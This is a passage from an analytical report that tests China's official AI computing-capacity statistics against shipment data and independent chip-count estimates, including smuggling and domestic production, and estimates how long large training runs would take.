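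CAICT left out phones, personal computers and small devices at the edge of the network. Together these have a lot of computing power, since CAICT equates 1 EFLOPS with about two million ordinary laptops, but developers don't train large models on laptops. CAICT also left out Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan because it lacked continuous data for them. Leaving out Hong Kong could matter under an international agreement, because a company could install accelerators there and rent them to mainland developers.

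The conversion to FP32 probably overstated capacity. CAICT's 104 EFLOPS of intelligent capacity for 2021, divided among some 500,000 AI servers, comes to roughly 200 trillion operations per second per server. A server with eight Nvidia A100s, among the best accelerators of the time, has a standard FP32 rating of only 156 trillion, and many of the servers were older or smaller. CAICT may have halved the chips' FP16 ratings, or used the faster 32-bit modes that some manufacturers advertise for AI work.

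Some of the results are hard to believe. For 2020, CAICT estimated that China had 52 percent of the world's intelligent computing power and the United States 19 percent, although it noted that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were investing a combined total of more than 25 billion dollars a quarter, mostly in very large data centres. A year later, its estimates were 45 percent for China and 28 percent for the United States. China may have bought many AI servers with small chips that CAICT rated too highly. The early figures are better evidence of growth than of how much computing power China had.

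### Why there are two totals for 2021

CAICT gives two figures for China's computing capacity in 2021, 202 EFLOPS and 140 EFLOPS. The larger is its own estimate from shipments and consists of 95 EFLOPS of general-purpose capacity, 104 of intelligent capacity and 3 of supercomputing. The smaller comes from MIIT and covers machines installed in data centres and AI computing centres. A server in a company's back office, or one not yet installed, would be in the first total but not the second.

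Ordinary servers account for little of the gap. China had 19 million servers in data centres at the end of 2021, almost as many as the 19.6 million general-purpose servers that manufacturers had shipped in six years. At CAICT's average speed, the 19 million would provide about 92 EFLOPS. Subtracting that from the ministry's total of 140 EFLOPS leaves 48 for everything else, less than half of CAICT's figure for AI alone. So either many AI servers were outside the facilities that the ministry counted, or the ministry rated their performance lower than CAICT did.

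The two methods also give different locations for the capacity. Beijing, Guangdong, Zhejiang, Shanghai and Jiangsu together accounted for 90 percent of the AI-server market. In the count of facilities, however, Hebei was among the four provinces with more than 12 EFLOPS each, and Guizhou and Inner Mongolia made the top ten. Shipment data are a poor starting point for a list of sites because they probably reflect the buyer's address, and a company in Beijing can install its servers in Hebei.

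### The published series

The later figures come from MIIT and the National Data Administration (NDA), and many announcements omit the numerical precision. People's Daily Online's Japanese-language report *中国のAI演算能力規模が世界2位に 報告書* (2026) labels the December 2025 figure as FP16, and 周 and 唐 do the same for June 2026. The end-2024 figures come from the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), which attributes them to MIIT. The March 2026 figure comes from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026).

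| Date | EFLOPS | Precision | Scope | Issuing body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 135 (56 intelligent) | FP32 | All computing, from shipments | CAICT |
| 2021 | 202 (104 intelligent) | FP32 | All computing, from shipments | CAICT |
| 2021 | 140 | Not stated | Computing facilities | MIIT |
| End of 2024 | 280 (90 intelligent) | Probably FP32 | All computing, probably in facilities | MIIT |
| March 2025 | 748 | Probably FP16 | Intelligent | MIIT |
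| June 2025 | 788 | Probably FP16 | Intelligent | MIIT |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | FP16 | Intelligent | NDA |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | Probably FP16 | Intelligent | MIIT |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | FP16 | Intelligent | MIIT |
| July 2026 | 2,450 | FP16 | Intelligent | NDA |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | Probably FP16 | Intelligent | MIIT |

The figures in this table from before and after the start of 2025 are not comparable, so drawing a single line through them will badly misrepresent the growth.

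### From 90 to 748 in one quarter

New machines cannot explain the rise in the official total from 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024 to 748 three months later. If both figures were in FP32, China would have installed the equivalent of about ten million H100s in those three months and then almost stopped installing machines, because the total grew by only 40 EFLOPS in the following quarter.

Market estimates from the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur have no such break. Gu reported in February 2025 that the two companies estimated China's intelligent computing power at 725.3 EFLOPS for 2024 and forecast 1,037.3 EFLOPS for 2025. China Telecom's cloud arm gives the companies' figure for 2022, and Global Times gives their forecast for 2026. The growth rates published by the two companies imply the figures for 2023 and 2025.

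| Year | IDC and Inspur (EFLOPS) | Official intelligent capacity (EFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 268 | No figure |
| 2023 | about 417 | 41 |
| 2024 | 725 | 90 |
| 2025 | about 1,371 | 1,590 |
| 2026 | 2,577 (forecast for the year) | 2,592 (by September) |

The official figure was an eighth of the market estimate for 2024 and 16 percent above it for 2025. The obvious explanation is a switch from FP32 to FP16, which would multiply an H100's rating by about 15 and an H20's by about 3 (the H20 is Nvidia's chip for China). A mixture of chips could easily account for the 8.3-fold difference between 90 and 748 exaflops.

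The ministry may also have started counting more machines. If it had been converting to FP32 as generously as CAICT seems to have done, the change of precision might only have doubled the figure, and a further fourfold increase would have to come from machines that the old count missed. The old count certainly missed some machines or rated them lower, because CAICT's shipment estimate for AI was already 104 EFLOPS in 2021, more than the ministry reported three years later.

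#### The "35 percent" mistake

Some reports in 2025 said the 748 EFLOPS made up 35 percent of China's total computing power. If that were right, the total would have been about 2,140 EFLOPS, and ordinary servers and supercomputers would have provided nearly 1,400 of it. They provided only 190 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, and IDC and Inspur put annual growth in general-purpose capacity at about 21 percent.

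The percentage probably comes from an old target. According to a China Mobile manager's speech that Huanqiu reported in 2024, MIIT's 2023 action plan aimed for 105 EFLOPS of intelligent capacity in 2025, or 35 percent of the total. The speech also gives 41 EFLOPS for the whole country in 2023, without stating the numerical precision, and 17 EFLOPS in FP16 for China Mobile alone. Dividing the second figure by the first would put China Mobile's share of national AI capacity at about 40 percent, which is far too high if the national figure is in FP32.

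In the new units, AI capacity makes up closer to 80 percent of the total, or 748 of 938 EFLOPS, with other capacity accounting for the remaining 190. One estimate for June 2025 put the total at 962 EFLOPS, of which 782 was intelligent computing. That leaves 180 EFLOPS of non-AI capacity, which had hardly changed. This suggests that the total combines AI chips measured in FP16 with ordinary servers measured in FP32. Measuring AI chips at a lower precision raises their share of such a total, even if nobody installs new hardware.

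### How the ministry probably counts now

MIIT could be basing its current figures on shipments, reports from its monitoring platforms, or a survey of data centres. A shipment count would be easy to update, and the official figures are roughly the same size as IDC's. But sales data record where the buyer is based, and MIIT's June 2026 regional breakdown put about a third of the capacity in the west, where few large buyers have their headquarters.

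The platforms do not hold enough capacity to be the only source of the official total. UDN reported that MIIT's platform for the computing internet had gathered 362 EFLOPS by the end of September 2026. That is 14 percent of the official total for that date. The NDA's monitoring platform had 1,450 EFLOPS in July. A third system, the China Computing Power Platform, might cover more, but no capacity figure is available for it. 周 and 唐 quote the MIIT official Xie Cun as saying in July that the ministry was building automated monitoring on that platform, so the system was apparently unfinished when he announced the June total.

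A survey of operators fits the evidence best. In January 2025, as part of a national exercise, Shanghai gave data-centre operators one week to enter their sites in MIIT's register, and the new series begins with the figure for the end of March. MIIT publishes each total about three weeks after the quarter ends, which gives operators enough time to send updates. According to ITHome's *工信部：我国已建成 5G 基站 525.4 万座，千兆光网 10G PON 端口达 3340 万个* (2026), which draws on the official transcript, Xie presented the September total under the heading of computing facilities. MIIT may add platform data for sites already connected.

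The counting method affects which machines are likely to be missing. Smuggled accelerators may never appear in a manufacturer's shipment data, but an operator could report them in a survey. A survey misses operators who don't reply, and the Shanghai notice exempts sites of up to 100 standard racks. A survey can also count the same machine twice if a data-centre company and the cloud provider that rents its building both report the accelerators inside and nobody removes the duplicates.

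### The rise in late 2025

MIIT did not widely publicise a total for September 2025, but it can be calculated from the growth rate. If 2,592 EFLOPS is 146 percent more than a year earlier, the September 2025 total was about 1,054 EFLOPS. On that basis, the additions in each quarter were as follows:

| Quarter | Added capacity (EFLOPS) |
|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 40 |
| July to September 2025 | 266 |
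| October to December 2025 | 536 |
| January to March 2026 | 292 |
| April to June 2026 | 303 |
| July to September 2026 | 407 |

The official total grew nearly twice as much in the last quarter of 2025 as in the quarter before or after, about 250 EFLOPS more than one would expect from those two quarters. This could reflect a burst of installation, the inclusion of existing machines that had not been counted before, or a change in the counting method.

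#### New installation

That much hardware would be expensive, but the cost is plausible. In 2025, Guizhou invested more than 22 billion yuan in computing facilities and its computing power nearly tripled to more than 150 EFLOPS, according to Xinhua's *China's "digital valley" reports computing power surge in 2025* (2026). That is roughly 220 million yuan for each added EFLOPS, or 220,000 yuan per H100-equivalent. At this price, 536 EFLOPS would cost about 118 billion yuan, almost half the total Caijing counted for the large investors and local projects in 2024.

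Spending was rising quickly, though, and operators and local officials had good reason to finish projects by December 2025, when both the 2023 action plan and the previous five-year plan ended. IDC and Inspur's eventual figure for 2025 was also about a third above their forecast from the start of the year. This supports a real increase in hardware, if China could obtain enough chips. The evidence is not fully independent, because CAICT has used IDC's data in its own estimates and the ministry may do so too.

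#### Wider coverage

The rack counts are also evidence of wider coverage. China had 10.85 million standard racks in operation in June 2025, according to MIIT figures in People's Daily, and 13.73 million at the end of the year, according to the NDA's annual report. The increase of 2.88 million in six months is more than three times the average pace since 2021.

At 2.5 kilowatts each, those racks could supply 7.2 gigawatts. The AI capacity added in the same half-year would need only about 1 gigawatt if it consisted of H100s, and perhaps two or three times that with less efficient chips. Some of the other racks may have been new and empty, or full of ordinary servers. But it seems more likely that officials found existing data centres they had not counted before, or that the NDA defines an operating rack more broadly than MIIT does.

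The first ten regions joined the China Computing Power Platform in August 2025, just before the quarter with the large increase. But if connecting a region added previously uncounted accelerators to the total, the other 21 regions should have caused a similar jump when they joined. All 21 had joined by September 2026, and additions that year were larger than in mid-2025 but fairly steady.

#### A change of method

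MIIT is unlikely to have changed the precision a second time. The figures for December and the following June are both labelled FP16. Moving to 8-bit arithmetic, or to the "sparse" ratings that Nvidia also advertises, would roughly double the rating of many chips, and doing so for the whole stock would have added about 1,000 EFLOPS in one step.

MIIT announced 2,185 EFLOPS for June 2026, up 177 percent from a year earlier, according to the news site ECNS. That growth rate implies a June 2025 figure of 789 EFLOPS, almost exactly the 788 that MIIT published at the time. Statistics offices that change their method usually recalculate earlier figures to keep them comparable. MIIT either had not changed its method or compared new figures with old ones without saying that the method had changed.

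The December figure comes from the NDA and the September one from MIIT, so a small difference in scope could exaggerate the quarter's growth. A large difference in scope is unlikely, because MIIT's five-year plan also uses the December figure of 1,590 EFLOPS. Most of the 536 EFLOPS was probably new hardware, but the extra 250 may include a good deal of hardware that was already running in September.

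### Checks against other official figures

MIIT's and the NDA's figures nearly match for most dates. In August 2025, the NDA's head, Liu Liehong, gave 780,000 PFLOPS, or 780 EFLOPS, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). MIIT's figure for the end of June was 788 EFLOPS. For March 2026, the two bodies gave 1,880 and 1,882 EFLOPS. Independent counts of such a fast-growing stock would rarely be this close, so the two bodies probably share their data, and their agreement adds little evidence that the figures are right.

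July 2026 is an exception. ServerNews set the NDA's 2,450 EFLOPS for that month beside MIIT's 2,185 for June without comment. Together, these figures imply that China added 265 EFLOPS in July but only 142 in August and September combined. With steady growth over the quarter, the July figure would have been about 2,320, or 130 less than the NDA reported. A single huge site may have opened in July. If not, the NDA was counting computing power that MIIT left out, equivalent to about 130,000 H100s, or five clusters that could each carry out a very large training run.

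Provincial figures are reasonably consistent with the national total. Inner Mongolia's 297 EFLOPS in May 2026 is one-seventh of the national total for that month, which is roughly 2,080 EFLOPS when interpolated from MIIT's March and June figures. According to Xinhua, more than 90 percent of Guizhou's capacity was intelligent, which makes at least 135 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. Together the two provinces account for about 60 percent of the 710 EFLOPS that MIIT placed in the west in June. That leaves a plausible 280 or so for the other ten western provinces and regions, including the hubs in Gansu and Ningxia and the cities of Chengdu and Chongqing, though the figures are from slightly different dates.

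Guizhou's spending also supports the FP16 reading. If its figures were in FP32, each EFLOPS would represent about 15,000 H100s, and the province would have paid less than 15,000 yuan for each one. In 2023, an H100 could sell for up to 200,000 yuan on the black market.

Comparisons with earlier years are much less reliable. If Guizhou's capacity nearly tripled in 2025, it was a little over 50 EFLOPS in 2024, or about 18 percent of the official national total of 280. Its share in 2021 was less than 9 percent. Guizhou probably used FP16 before the ministry did. Jiangsu, first in CAICT's 2021 list of facilities, had more than 12 EFLOPS that year, but that figure included ordinary servers and was probably in FP32, so it cannot be compared with Inner Mongolia's 297 EFLOPS.

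A proper check would compare the national figure with the sum of the figures for all 31 provincial-level regions, using the same date and numerical precision. But if the provinces and the ministry used the same returns from data centres, this would mainly test the arithmetic, because any cluster an operator left out of its return would be missing from both totals.

### What a declaration would have to add

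The same exaflop figure can describe very different hardware. One percent of the September total, 26 EFLOPS, could be 26,000 H100s in one building or 176,000 H20s serving chatbots at a hundred sites. An inspector would treat these cases very differently, but the national series lacks several pieces of information needed to tell them apart.

| Field | In the published series |
|---|---|
| Address, owner and operator of each site | Regional shares only |
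| Make, model and number of accelerators | None |
| Basis of the speed rating | Precision in some announcements; dense or sparse never specified |
| Network joining the accelerators | None |
| Dates of installation, removal and transfer | Quarterly or monthly totals only |
| Accelerators installed, working or in storage | None |
| Treatment of military, overseas and Hong Kong sites | Not specified |

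The most useful addition to the official figures would be the model and number of the accelerators. Another government could then look up the ratings and calculate the capacity at any numerical precision, without relying on Chinese officials' conversions.

With dated declarations, inspectors could track machines over time. If a site declared 20,000 accelerators in one quarter and 12,000 in the next, they could ask where the other 8,000 had gone. In the national total, new installations elsewhere would hide the loss. China added about 407 EFLOPS between June and September 2026, so the total would still have risen by more than 380 EFLOPS if the owner of a 26-EFLOPS cluster had stopped reporting it.

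## Whether independent chip estimates match the official total

In 2026, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both published estimates of the computing capacity of accelerators inside China. Their figures are close to the official total, though with wide margins of error. To make such estimates without relying on Chinese officials, analysts work out how many accelerators of each model reached the country, multiply each count by the model's rated speed, and add up the results.

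Unlike a tally of known data centres, a chip count can include accelerators at sites that nobody outside China has found. The Federal Reserve (2026) charted China's AI capacity from verified sites and treated the result as a lower bound because the list was incomplete and China discloses little.

### ChinaTalk's count of chips

The supply-side part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), by Aqib Zakaria, converts each chip to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing its peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. The official total uses 16-bit speeds, but this makes little difference because most of these chips run about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Nvidia's H20, for example, has about 15 percent of the H100's speed at either precision.

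| Origin of the chips | Median estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| **Inside China** | **about 1.8 million** | |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Zakaria is most confident in the estimates of legal imports, because Nvidia and its American rival AMD are listed companies that report their sales. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, but these amount to only 224,000 H100e. The roughly 116,000 H800s they bought in 2023 each count as one H100e, because Nvidia slowed the chip's connections to other chips but not its arithmetic. Among legal imports, the estimate is least certain for A100s from before the October 2022 export controls, because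 Nvidia sold that model worldwide and Zakaria had to estimate China's share.

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made capacity, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the faster 910Cs. Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, but they add only 70,500 H100e. Some of the figures for smaller companies end in mid-2025, and Zakaria left out a few companies that publish no specifications, so the domestic figure may be slightly low.

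The estimate for chips rented abroad is the weakest. Its largest uncertain item is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, linked to ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. Zakaria also added an allowance for undiscovered rentals. He asked the four big American cloud companies how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers, and none would tell him.

### How many chips were smuggled

Zakaria took his smuggling figure for 2024 from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which estimated that about 140,000 chips had entered China illegally. He counted each chip as one H100e. For 2025 he ran a simulation 200,000 times, drawing the uncertain quantities at random each time, and got a median of 312,000 H100e. That was 30 percent higher than his earlier median of 240,000, because American prosecutors had since accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting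 about 2.5 billion dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 higher, at 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch estimated the total from both ends of the smuggling route.

Using evidence from outside China, Epoch listed indictments and press investigations involving chips that had left legal supply chains. These allegations total almost 300,000 H100e, mostly from two cases, Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch lowered this total to account for claims that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median estimate was 530,000 H100e.

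On the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in banned chips by the number of chips each sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who do not use dealers, to get an estimate of 700,000 chips. Journalists had found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024, but sales per dealer could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

Epoch's estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's because it includes more chips and assumes more powerful ones. By Epoch's comparison, its median of 466,000 smuggled chips is 23 percent higher than ChinaTalk's 378,000, but the gap is 47 percent in H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and a Blackwell B200 counts as roughly 2.5 H100s. For 2024, though, Zakaria's conversion was probably too high. Epoch calculates that the think tank's estimate amounts to only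 103,000 H100e, because about a third of those chips would have been older A100s.

Trade records confirm that smuggling happens, but they don't establish its scale. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only 0.6 billion of exports. If the 3.2 billion dollar difference was all spent on AI servers, it would buy about 180,000 H100e at the price per H100e in the Supermicro case. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified only 50 diverted shipments, worth 13.4 million dollars. It counted only chips named explicitly in documents from a six-month window, and warned that the total was almost certainly too low.

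### The estimate from demand

The demand-side part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, written by Nick Corvino, estimates how many chips China would need for the AI work it does. Corvino and Zakaria each estimated about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e), and they compared results only after finishing.

Corvino's calculation has four steps:

1. He estimated that chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other uses of finished models keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock.
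2. He assumed that chips installed for this work are busy 55 percent of the time, so China needs about 431,000 of them.
3. He estimated training at 298 million H100e-hours a year, starting from the training time that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raising it by half for likely underreporting. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80 percent utilisation, this takes another 128,000 H100e, for a total of about 558,000.
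4. He assumed that only 20 percent of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, and divided 558,000 by 0.2 to get 2.8 million.

The fourth step seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 installed chips already include those that are idle at any given moment, so Corvino should have applied the 20 percent rate to the number actually working. That number is 271,000, made up of 237,000 for inference and an average of about 34,000 for training. Dividing it by 0.2 gives about 1.4 million H100e, about half his published figure.

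Even without this correction, the result depends largely on the assumed utilisation rate. Corvino's method gives 5.6 million H100e at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent. He based his 20 percent figure on conversations and other people's estimates, which are likely to come from the same unsettled debate about idle data centres.

His estimates of demand are also uncertain. For business use, the largest kind of inference in his calculation, he assumed that one H100e processes about 0.8 million tokens an hour. At that rate, 300 trillion tokens a day, the rough figure used earlier for July 2026, would require almost 16 million H100e, six times the official stock in September. Most tokens must therefore take much less computing to process than he assumed, or the official token count must include a great deal of very light work.

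The agreement between the two ChinaTalk estimates therefore adds little confidence. Corvino's work is more useful for showing which facts are missing, above all how much of the time Chinese accelerators are in use.

### Comparing the count with the official total

The official total for the end of March 2026 was 1,882 EFLOPS. *Computing power is productivity* (沈, 2026) labels this figure FP16, which supports the reading used here. If read as dense FP16, the total equals about 1.9 million H100 equivalents.

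ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100e for chips inside China is the right one to compare with the official total from the industry ministry (MIIT). Its headline figure of 2.8 million includes another million H100e in other countries, so using it would wrongly suggest that MIIT had missed a third of China's capacity. The ministry appears to compile its total from data centres in China, and nothing suggests that it includes machines ByteDance rents in Malaysia.

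Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies could use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating with them. This argument is weak, because accelerators in Johor exchange results with one another, and their distance from Beijing hardly affects training speed. A reader of the article made a similar objection and suggested that rules on sending Chinese users' data abroad were a bigger obstacle. Chips abroad don't belong in the comparison with the official total, but they could matter under an agreement on training runs.

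Most of ChinaTalk's data ends in December 2025, when the official total was 1,590 EFLOPS, or about 1.6 million H100e. ChinaTalk's count is 13 percent above that total and 4 percent below the March total. Either comparison is reasonable because chips can take months to install.

Epoch's research implies a similar number. Its report on smuggling describes the nearly 300,000 H100e in known allegations as a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself, so those two sources must have supplied about 1.2 million. Adding the median smuggling estimate gives nearly 1.9 million at the end of 2025. The uncertainty about smuggling alone gives a range of about 1.5 to 2.8 million.

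The ChinaTalk and Epoch estimates do not confirm each other, however, because Zakaria used Epoch's data for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, which make up almost two-thirds of his count for China. The match with the official total is more informative because Zakaria's article does not use the official figure. A reader brought it up in the comments.

#### What the match can establish

MIIT never specifies in its announcements whether it adds up dense or sparse chip ratings, but the match with ChinaTalk's estimate is good evidence that it uses dense ones. If it used sparse ratings, 1,882 EFLOPS would equal only about 950,000 H100e, half of ChinaTalk's estimate.

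The match is much weaker evidence that MIIT has counted every chip. Adding the lower ends of ChinaTalk's ranges gives 1.15 million H100e inside China, and adding the upper ends gives 3.0 million. The 90 percent range for the sum is narrower, because the three estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. At the upper end, MIIT would have missed about 1.1 million H100e, enough for more than 40 clusters of 26,000. At the lower end, its total would be about 750,000 H100e too high.

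Large errors could also cancel out. For example, MIIT might miss most of the smuggled chips but count some other machines twice. ChinaTalk's median for legal imports and Chinese-made chips alone is 1.37 million H100e, about 240,000 short of the official total for December. That gap is about three times the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts at 81,000 H100e. It is only weak evidence that companies report at least some of their smuggled chips, because the estimate for Chinese-made chips could easily be wrong by 240,000.

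Failed chips are a smaller problem. Neither ChinaTalk nor Epoch subtracts them, but most of the stock is new. If every A100 and A800 that China bought legally had already failed, ChinaTalk's count would fall by only about 100,000 H100e.

Relying on rated speed is a bigger limitation when estimating training capacity. Both the official total and the chip counts count an Ascend 910C as about three-quarters of an H100, regardless of how well it works in practice. Epoch AI reports in a study of Huawei's production that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software has probably improved since, but the official total and the chip counts can match while both overstate how much training the chips could do.

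### Why estimates of China's share differ

Epoch estimates that the world had about 20 million H100e of AI capacity at the end of 2025. Published estimates of China's share range from about 5 to 14 percent. The estimates differ mostly because analysts include different chips.

| China's share | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Just over 5 percent | Chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei only, without smuggled chips |
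| About 10 percent | Chips that have ended up in China since 2022, including those made there |
| About 14 percent | ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e, including chips rented abroad |

The lowest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The project records who owns chips rather than who uses them (Epoch AI, *Data on AI Chip Owners*, 2026), so a chip that a Chinese company rents from Oracle counts as Oracle's.

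The 10 percent comes from a database Epoch published in October 2026, which uses customs records and estimates of domestic production. Customs records may include some chips that left other countries illegally, as the Malaysian figures suggest. Selling such chips is not illegal in China, so an importer may have no reason to hide them from Chinese customs.

The 5 percent figure rises to nearly 10 percent when smuggled chips and chips from Chinese companies other than Huawei are added. Just over 5 percent of 20 million H100e is a little more than 1 million. Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips adds about 3 percentage points, and the other Chinese companies add another 1, which brings the total to between 9 and 10 percent, or nearly 2 million H100e.

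This calculation assumes that the October share applies roughly to the stock at the end of 2025, but world capacity has grown very quickly since then. If China's share was also 10 percent in mid-2026, when the world may have had about 32 million H100e, China would have had more than 3 million, well above the official 2.2 million for that date. The customs-based share therefore supports the official total only if the period it covers ends early enough.

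### Whether known supply explains the growth

Chip estimates can also test how quickly the official total has grown, because China can't have installed more chips than it made, bought, smuggled or already had in storage. The total rose by 536 EFLOPS in the last quarter of 2025, or about 540,000 H100e, and by another 1,002 EFLOPS in the first nine months of 2026, or about 1 million H100e.

China's official total grew almost 2.5-fold in the year to September 2026. That pace is not unusual, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a 2.6-fold increase in computing capacity over a year, based on worldwide chip sales. But American export controls limit what China can buy, so the source of its added capacity still needs explaining.

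Epoch estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. If the mix of 910Bs and 910Cs was the same as Epoch assumes for late 2024 and 2025 combined, those chips provide about 500,000 H100e. Epoch also assumes Huawei accounts for 80 percent of China's output of AI computing power, which leaves about 125,000 H100e for the other companies.

Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, or 880,000 H100e. It expects half of the chips to be Ascend 950PRs, a new inference chip that uses slower but easier-to-obtain memory. Another 320,000 are expected to be 950DTs, which Huawei planned to ship only in the last quarter. Depending on whether any 950DTs arrived early, Huawei would have supplied between 530,000 and 660,000 H100e by the end of September.

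The table combines these figures, with production assumed to be steady within each year. The smuggling figures use ChinaTalk's and Epoch's medians for 2025, with the same rate assumed for 2026.

| H100e | Average quarter of 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 125,000 | 530,000 to 660,000 |
| Other Chinese companies | 30,000 | 130,000 to 165,000 |
| Smuggled | 80,000 to 120,000 | 230,000 to 360,000 |
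| Legal imports | Few after April | Unknown |
| **Known supply** | **235,000 to 275,000** | **890,000 to 1.19 million** |
| **Official increase** | **540,000 (last quarter)** | **1.01 million** |

#### The last quarter of 2025

An average quarter's supply accounts for only about half of the official increase. Even if Huawei and the other Chinese companies delivered half their annual output in the last three months, and smuggling matched Epoch's higher estimate, the total would be about 430,000 H100e, which is 110,000 less than the official increase. Legal imports probably contributed little. The United States stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, but China then restricted them.

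The increase is easier to explain if the official total was catching up with chips already in the country. Subtracting half a year's supply from ChinaTalk's count for the end of 2025 leaves about 1.35 million H100e in China in mid-2025, compared with an official total of 800,000 that June. By December, the gap had narrowed from about 550,000 to 210,000.

Some of these chips may have spent months in warehouses while companies finished their data centres. Chinese customers had bought H20s totalling about 220,000 H100e by April 2025, enough to account for much of the gap if many were still uninstalled that summer. Other chips may have already been running in data centres that MIIT had not yet counted. The chip estimates cannot distinguish between these explanations, but they make it unlikely that all the growth reported for the last quarter came from chips delivered in that quarter.

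#### The first nine months of 2026

Known supply covers the 2026 increase if smuggling continued at about its 2025 rate, which is uncertain because American authorities had disrupted several large operations. Without smuggled chips, domestic production would have supplied 660,000 to 825,000 H100e, leaving a gap of roughly 190,000 to 350,000. Chips left over from 2025 could fill much of that gap.

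Legal imports could account for the rest. In April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export the H200, which does arithmetic at about the same speed as the H100. ChinaTalk left pending orders out of its count because regulators had not settled them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a scenario in which the United States allows three million H200s into China in 2026. That many chips would provide more computing power than the official total for September, so if the official figures are roughly right, China had installed far fewer by then.

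The conclusion that known supply can explain the growth is an inference from separate estimates. No source traces particular chip shipments into the official total, and several rows of the table are likely to be off by 100,000 H100e or more.

The test should become stricter after 2026, because Epoch expects Huawei to use up its share of China's foreign high-bandwidth memory that year. Huawei has depended on this stacked memory, which sits beside an AI chip's processor, and Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks before American controls took effect. Epoch estimates that Huawei could produce about 1 million H100e a year by 2028 with only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. The official total grew by 407 EFLOPS in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to more than 1.6 million H100e a year. If it keeps growing that fast in 2027 and 2028 without large legal imports, much of the hardware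 will have to come from smugglers, other Chinese companies or Huawei chips with slower memory. If outsiders cannot find enough chips from those sources, they will have good reason to doubt the official figures.

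## Whether pooled capacity could carry a large training run

China has enough accelerators for a very large training run, according to both the official total and outside chip counts. But they are spread over hundreds of sites, and the accelerators used in a training run must work together as one machine.

### How long a run would take

The length of a run depends on three numbers:

time = total operations ÷ (rated speed × fraction achieved)

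A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 50 times the European threshold, makes a good test case. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 took that many to train, the largest estimate it had published by September 2025. Later models may well have taken more.

It is reasonable to assume that Chinese chips achieve 30 percent of their rated speed in training. Huawei reported that figure for a carefully tuned run on about 6,000 of its Ascend processors (Cunningham, 2026, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*). The Ascend 910C is rated at 752 trillion FP16 operations per second (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). Ten thousand of these cards are therefore rated at 7.5 EFLOPS and would achieve about 2.3 EFLOPS. They would need 220 million seconds, or seven years, to complete the run.

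| Capacity | Rated speed (FP16) | 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 5 × 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 Ascend 910Cs | 7.5 EFLOPS | 7 years | 257 days |
| 100,000 Ascend 910Cs | 75 EFLOPS | 257 days | 26 days |
| Huawei's Horinger site | 80 EFLOPS | 241 days | 24 days |
| Capacity the state could schedule, end of 2025 | 110 EFLOPS | 175 days | 18 days |
| 10 percent of the September 2026 total | 259 EFLOPS | 74 days | 7 days |

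Scattered accelerators don't work together as well as they would in one building, but the last two rows assume that they do. Ten percent of the national total would also be a lot to collect, nearly as much as all of Inner Mongolia had in May 2026.

Even for a single site, these times are optimistic because they leave out interruptions. Cunningham assumes that a large Ascend cluster makes progress only 40 to 75 percent of the time and loses the rest to failures, restarts and communication delays. Horinger would then need 11 to 20 months for the larger run and one to two months for the smaller.

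Developers also need computing power before the final run, to compare designs and train smaller trial versions. Cunningham estimates that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a model. A developer would therefore need a large cluster for much longer than the table suggests, or a second set of machines for the experiments.

### Why a pool is not one machine

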